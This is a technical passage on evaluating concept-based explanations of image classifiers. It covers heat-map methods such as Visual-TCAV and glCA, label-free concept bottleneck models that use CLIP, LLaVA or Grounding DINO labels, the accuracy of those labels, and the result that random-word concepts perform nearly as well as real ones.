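In this example, local concepts are enough for "blurry". For "young", the patches contain nearly all the evidence but the list of named concepts is incomplete, so the analyst should look for missing attributes, perhaps wrinkles or skin texture. For "oval face", the whole-image predictor beats guessing by 27 points and the named concepts by only 10, so an explanation based on these concepts would leave out most of the relevant information. Adding more names for small parts would hardly help, because even a predictor that can use anything in the patches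 falls 15 points short of the whole-image predictor.

The "attractive" row has a different problem, which is that the whole-image predictor exceeds the ceiling. This suggests that the dataset's labels follow a pattern the two annotators don't share. The original workers may have had similar tastes, or the labels may depend on something like make-up. It makes sense to work out what the label means before asking whether parts can explain it.

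Several details can spoil the comparison:

- The local concept scores should come from crops. If a network sees the whole face, its score for "pointed chin" may already contain information about the face's shape.
- A weighted sum can fail because the concepts matter only in combination. The analyst should also try a small neural network on the same scores before blaming the concepts.
- Photographs of the same person shouldn't appear in both the training and the test images, since a predictor could recognise the person.
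- With 1,000 test images, each accuracy has a margin of error of two to three points. The small differences in the "blurry" row could easily be due to chance.

Brendel and Bethge suggest using BagNets to find a lower bound on the performance achievable on a task at a given patch size. Repeating the test with larger patches would show roughly the distance over which the arrangement of parts matters. If accuracy for "oval face" rises only when a patch covers half the face, the attribute is global in practice as well as by definition.

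The test so far concerns the attribute itself. To explain a particular classifier that outputs "oval face", the analyst should train the predictors to match the classifier's outputs instead of human labels. Annotator agreement then no longer limits how accurate the predictors can be. The classifier's output might depend on a local cue, such as long hair at the sides of the face. Local concepts would then explain the output well even though they can't capture the attribute.

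### What a heat map shows for a global attribute

Some methods draw a map of where a network finds a concept. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, start with a CAV and average it over all positions, which leaves one weight $p_i$ for each type of unit $i$ in a layer. At each position $u$ of the layer's grid, the map's value is

$$M_u=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_i p_i F_{u,i}\Big)$$

where $F_{u,i}$ is the activation of unit type $i$ at that position. The method also calculates how much the concept contributes to a class. This second number is needed because maps can overlap. On a golf ball, "spherical" and "dimples" occupy the same pixels, so their maps can look alike even if one matters far more to the classifier.

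The formula scores each position separately and uses the same weights everywhere. A map for "oval face" could show a strong response at the chin, but not whether that response depends on how the chin relates to the forehead. If the units at the chin receive information from the whole outline, a reader who concludes that the network judges ovalness by the chin would be wrong. De Santis and colleagues warn of a similar problem in vision transformers, where the representation of one patch can contain evidence from other regions. An attribute like "blurry" might also produce a faint response across the whole picture. The method could erase this response, because it sets to zero any value below a level typical of images without the concept.

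The method did well in a test with known answers, where some networks had learned to rely on lettered tags in the images and others on the objects. But tags and objects each occupy a specific part of the image, so the test can't show how reliable the maps are for an attribute of the whole image.

Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*, trace a concept back to single pixels. ("Global" in their title refers to concept directions that apply to the whole model.) Their method, glCA, works backwards from a network's output and divides the credit for it among the units of each layer. At a chosen layer, it keeps only the credit that lies along the concept's direction, and then continues to the pixels. They score the resulting map by the share of positive credit inside the area that annotators have outlined:

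$$\mu=\frac{\text{positive credit inside the concept's area}}{\text{total positive credit}}$$

For a global attribute, the area is the whole image and $\mu$ is always 1, so this score is as uninformative as the locality metrics. They used it to evaluate the concepts "ear", "eye", "plant" and "wheel".

Even for local concepts such as "wheel", the maps often included other parts of the object and the background when they correlated with the concept. Pictures with a similar response to "wheel" tended to show wheels of similar size and orientation on similar vehicles. A reader can see when a map of "wheel" extends beyond the wheel. But "young" has no correct area to compare a map with, so a map that covers the hair, skin and collar might mean that the network uses the whole picture or that it relies on clothes.

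Changing the attribute itself is a more informative experiment. An analyst can apply a blur filter and check whether the score for "blurry" rises. Squeezing a photograph of a round face from the sides makes its outline more oval while leaving most small patches nearly unchanged. It also narrows the eyes and nose, so the analyst should compare it with a version in which only the eyes and nose are narrowed. If the score for "oval face" rises just as much in that version, the classifier is probably responding to those features rather than to the outline.

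## Letting a vision-language model apply the labels

At ten seconds per attribute per image, a person would need about 3,500 hours to label CUB's roughly 5,900 training photographs for 211 attributes. A vision-language model can score the same photographs in an afternoon. Many newer concept bottleneck models (CBMs) therefore use no human concept labels. People or a language model supply the attribute names, and a vision-language model applies them to the images.

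### From class names to a classifier

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) start with an ordinary image network and a list of class names. For each class, they ask the language model GPT-3 to list the most important features for recognising it, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. For "scuba diver", the output includes "flippers" and "a diving tank".

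Five automatic filters then shorten the list. The table shows their effect on the 177 initial candidates for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as "horse" and "truck".

| A candidate goes if | Examples | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| it is longer than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| it is too similar to a class name | "a car", "truck driver" | 164 |
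| it is too similar to another candidate | "4 wheels", "the ocean" | 154 |
| even its best-matching images score low | "legs", "passengers" | 147 |
| the network can't reproduce its scores | "a wheel", "a house" | 142 |

The last two filters test whether the two models can handle a phrase, not whether the pictures show what it describes. They removed "legs" and "a wheel" even though the dataset has many pictures of horses and trucks.

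The scores come from CLIP, which turns an image $x_i$ and a phrase $t_j$ into vectors of the same length. Their product is the concept score:

$$P_{ij}=E_I(x_i)\cdot E_T(t_j)$$

Next, Oikarinen and colleagues add a concept layer to the original network, with one unit per phrase. Let $q$ be a unit's outputs on all the training images and $p$ the CLIP scores for its phrase, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Training maximises

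$$\frac{q^3\cdot p^3}{\lVert q^3\rVert\,\lVert p^3\rVert}$$

where the cubes apply to each image's value separately. Cubing turns a value of 3 into 27 but leaves 1 unchanged, so the match depends mostly on the images with extreme scores.

The last step fits a sparse linear layer from concepts to classes, with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. The resulting Label-free CBM identified 74.3% of the CUB birds, compared with 76.7% for the original network. On ImageNet, it used 4,505 concepts that nobody had labelled and reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the original network.

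Others have adapted this procedure to specialised images. For chest x-rays, *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a version of CLIP trained on medical images and turns each concept's scores into yes/no labels by sorting them into two clusters. This is risky because clustering always produces a "yes" group, even for a finding that CLIP can't recognise.

### Asking a detector whether the attribute is there

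A CLIP score describes how well a phrase fits the whole picture, and it can be high for a phrase that describes nothing visible, such as "loud music", one of Label-free CBM's concepts. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) replaces the scores with labels from Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around whatever matches a phrase. An image gets a "yes" for a concept if the detector finds at least one box with a confidence above 0.15. VLG-CBM drops phrases that never get a box. During training, it also crops some images to a single box and labels the crop with that box's concept alone, which gives the concept layer examples of a bill without the rest of the bird.

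VLG-CBM's explanations were more direct than Label-free CBM's. On CUB, absences such as "NOT a red crest on the head" made up 23.1% of the top five reasons in Label-free CBM's explanations, compared with 0.6% in VLG-CBM's.

However, the detector only receives the phrases that GPT-3 listed for the image's own class. If the list for Blue Jays contains "blue crown" and the list for another blue-crowned species doesn't, every photograph of the other species is labeled "no" for that phrase, even when the blue crown is visible. Unlike class-level labels, these labels can differ between two photographs of the same species, but they still depend on the image's class as well as its content.

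### Which problems of human labels remain

Labeling with CLIP costs far less than paying annotators. Disagreement between annotators is also no longer visible, because CLIP gives the same image and phrase the same score every time. But this consistency doesn't settle what a phrase means. Two people who disagree about "rufous" can explain their reasons and write a rule, whereas CLIP's boundary between rufous and red depends on the captions in its training data, and nobody can look it up.

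Explanations can also vary with the choice of names. When Oikarinen and colleagues generated the ImageNet concepts a second time, accuracy hardly changed (71.9%), but the explanations for the same photograph could use quite different concepts and weights.

Wrong values are easier to measure, because CUB has human labels to compare with. In *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort*, Kim, Wang and Qiu (2024) asked LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, a yes/no question about each of the usual 112 attributes. Srivastava and colleagues tested Grounding DINO on the same attributes at three confidence thresholds. In the table, recall is the share of the human "yes" labels that the model also marked "yes", and precision is the share of the model's "yes" labels that match the human labels. Both are averages over the attributes.

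| Source of the labels | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| Grounding DINO, threshold 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Grounding DINO, threshold 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Grounding DINO, threshold 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Always "yes", if a fifth of the human labels are "yes" | 1.00 | 0.20 |

By these averages, LLaVA was hardly better than a program that always outputs "yes". If a fifth of the human labels are "yes", LLaVA answered "yes" to nearly nine questions in ten, or almost 100 attributes per bird. Mistakes in the human labels can't explain that, since the attributes include alternative bill colours and no bird has them all. This version of LLaVA dates from 2023 and newer models probably do better, so its error rate is a poor estimate of theirs. The result is still a good reason to measure the error rate of whichever model one uses.

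Grounding DINO's precision looks much better, but this may be largely because of which attributes the test asked about. Srivastava and colleagues don't say whether this test was also limited to attributes from the species' own list. If it was, a detector that always found a box would also get high precision, because most of those attributes are present. Raising the threshold removed true and false labels in about equal proportion, so precision stayed flat, which is consistent with this explanation. The detector's confidence was therefore of little use for telling which labels were right.

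Mechanical Turk workers have also rated Label-free CBM's concepts directly. They saw the ten ImageNet images that scored highest for a concept, and 76.4% of their ratings agreed that the concept's name matched. The figure was 65.2% for single units of the original network, which an automatic method had named. This test is rather lenient because it covers only the ten highest-scoring images and can't reveal images where the model missed the attribute.

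Using a vision-language model doesn't remove the correlation between attributes and classes either. The captioned photographs it is trained on include many ordinary Blue Jays, and on the altered birds in SUB, even the best vision-language model picked the new attribute less than half the time.

Concept scores from a vision-language model may depend on the image's background more than human labels do. Kim, Wang and Qiu tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of CUB birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. They took concept scores for the 112 bird attributes, none of which describes the background, and trained a classifier to predict the background from them. The classifier was right 72.8% of the time with scores from CLIP and 53.0% with scores from a CBM trained on human labels, where guessing would be right half the time. A CLIP score for "black bill" evidently depends partly on the water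 behind the bird. Some of the gap may arise because the CLIP scores were continuous and the human labels were yes or no.

The difference matters in separating landbirds from waterbirds, where most training pictures of waterbirds show water. The table gives the accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background. All the models except Label-free CBM used the 112 attributes.

| Source of the concept values | Accuracy on the hardest combination |
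|---|---|
| Human labels | 85.0% |
| LLaVA's yes/no labels | 80.8% |
| CLIP scores (Label-free CBM) | 55.0% |
| CLIP scores (another CBM) | 31.6% |

LLaVA's labels did surprisingly well here given their low precision. Labels with many false positives can still separate two broad groups of birds if the errors aren't correlated with the background. But averaged over all the pictures, the model with LLaVA's labels was 83.8% accurate, compared with 98.4% for the one with human labels.

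Removing the background before asking can help. In photographs of can openers and letter openers, LLaVA often output "yes" for "wood material" when the object lay on a wooden table. After Kim, Wang and Qiu used other models to isolate the main object, the share of can openers marked as wooden fell from 21% to 3%, and that of letter openers from 41% to 11%. They didn't compare the new answers with human labels, so some of the "yes" answers that disappeared may have been right.

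VLG-CBM uses a detector's boxes to make the training labels, but its concept layer still receives activations from the whole image, so the boxes are less of a safeguard than they seem. When Srivastava and colleagues tested it on CUB birds with new backgrounds, it identified 69.8% of the species, the same as the standard network. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) mentions a variant that also predicts where each concept is active, which at least lets a reader see when a concept is misplaced.

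### Random words work almost as well

In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) gave several of these models the concept names from human-labelled datasets, so that the choice of names couldn't cause any difference between the machine and human labels. The machine labels still differed considerably from the experts' on some tasks, and the models often predicted the right class from poor concepts.

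A classifier can be accurate even when its concepts are meaningless or irrelevant to the images. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) replaced GPT-3's bird attributes with random combinations of one to five English words. With 512 of these, the classifier identified birds in the CUB dataset as accurately as with 512 real attributes. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports over 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes with concepts such as "yeoxs", and also with vocabulary from an article on Roman law.

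A small example shows why. Suppose a network describes each image by two activations, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and $z_1$ alone identifies dogs. The concept layer has two meaningless units, "fifth" with the value $z_1+z_2$ and "jurisprudence" with the value $z_1+2z_2$. The class layer can recover what it needs:

$$z_1=2\times\text{fifth}-\text{jurisprudence}$$

The classifier recognises dogs perfectly, and its explanation lists "fifth" as the main reason.

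Srivastava and colleagues prove a general version. Let the network have $d$ activations and the concept layer $k$ units with random weights. For any linear classifier on the activations, with weights $w$, the best linear classifier on the random concepts has an expected squared error of at most

$$\lambda_{\max}\Big(1-\frac{k}{d}\Big)\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ measures how widely the activations vary. The bound shrinks as $k$ grows, and once there are as many concepts as activations, the error is zero.

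High task accuracy is therefore almost no evidence that a concept score measures the concept it is named after. Accuracy is informative only when compared with the accuracy obtained using nonsense concepts under the same conditions.

### Making the names matter

One response is to limit how many concepts each class can use. In the bird experiment, random words did much worse than real attributes when only 64 were used. Srivastava and colleagues keep the long list but limit the *number of effective concepts* (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights per class, and recommend an NEC of five. Showing only the five largest weights of a model that uses more isn't enough, because deleting the others changed 49% of Label-free CBM's predictions on CUB.

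This is the task accuracy at an NEC of five:

| Dataset and underlying network | Random concept layer | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| CUB, network trained on CUB | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, network trained on ImageNet | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |

The limit exposes random concepts fairly well when the underlying network is CLIP. But when the network has already learned the 200 bird species, random concepts reach 68.9% and beat Label-free CBM by 15 points. That network's activations separate the species, so a few of 512 random directions probably pick out any given species. A low NEC keeps an explanation short, but its five concepts can still be wrong.

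*AnyBottle* (2026) also aims to use fewer concepts. It adds them one at a time, choosing each one to fix the classifier's current mistakes, and the finished model uses fewer of them on easy images.

Tapli and colleagues blame the linear concept layer, because two linear layers in a row, $W_F W_c f(x)$, are equivalent to a single linear layer applied directly to the activations $f(x)$. They make the concept layer nonlinear and train it to reproduce the vision-language model's scores. Irrelevant words then lower accuracy by about 25 points on the 100 ImageNet classes, but with linear layers they barely lower it.

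Accuracy with irrelevant words is still roughly 60%, where guessing would give 1%. The vision-language model's score for "yeoxs" is a weighted sum of the numbers that describe the image, so a layer that reproduced enough such scores perfectly would pass on a lot of information about it. Accuracy may have dropped partly because these scores are hard to learn. Tapli and colleagues say that their final model needs further tests for leakage.

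They also propose a check to run before training. It takes the 100 highest concept scores for an image, converts them to shares that add up to 1, and computes the entropy. A low value means that a few concepts stand out, and the maximum is 4.61. For ImageNet, the average was 3.66 with GPT-3's concepts and 4.50 with concepts from Roman law. For CUB, it was 4.31 with the human-chosen attributes and 4.49 with Roman law. By this measure, the bird attributes were only slightly more distinctive than legal terms, which is a reason to be wary of letting the vision-language model label them.

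### Dividing the work

A model is a reasonable first choice for labelling common objects and parts whose presence people can confirm by pointing, such as "bed", "wheel" or "eyeglasses". People should label fine distinctions, such as rufous versus red, and attributes that depend on the arrangement of the whole picture. Using a model to label "attractive" only adds another standard of attractiveness, one that nobody knows. Oikarinen and colleagues advise using human labels, where they exist, in specialised fields such as medicine.

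For each attribute a model labels, two people should check about 200 images it marked "yes" and 200 it marked "no", as in an audit of human labels. Rare attributes need a larger "no" sample. Suppose a model marks 6,000 of 100,000 images "yes" and 80% of these are right. If people find no mistakes among 200 "no" labels, up to 1.5% of all the "no" labels could still be wrong. That would be about 1,400 missed images, compared with 4,800 found. Many of the misses probably have scores just below the cut-off, so it makes sense to sample that range separately. The check should also include images that show only one of two related attributes and images with unusual backgrounds.

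When a vision-language model fails to label an attribute well, people don't have to label every image themselves. In *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), experts label a small share of the images and a Gaussian process spreads these labels to the rest. It predicts an attribute from the labelled images whose vectors in the vision-language model are closest, and becomes less certain as the distance grows. With as little as 1% of the data labelled, the concepts were more accurate than with machine labels alone. In CUB, though, 1% is about 60 photographs, so an attribute found on one bird in twenty would have only three examples. Experts' time would be better spent on images that probably show the attribute. The Gaussian process's uncertainty can also help determine which concepts to ask experts about next.

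Anyone who publishes such an explanation should give the exact version of each model, the prompts, the cut-offs and the phrases that the filters removed. For each attribute, they should report the precision and recall from the human check, the number of images checked, and whether the model saw the class name or a list made from it. They should also report the task accuracy alongside that of random concepts, using the same network and the same number of concepts per class.
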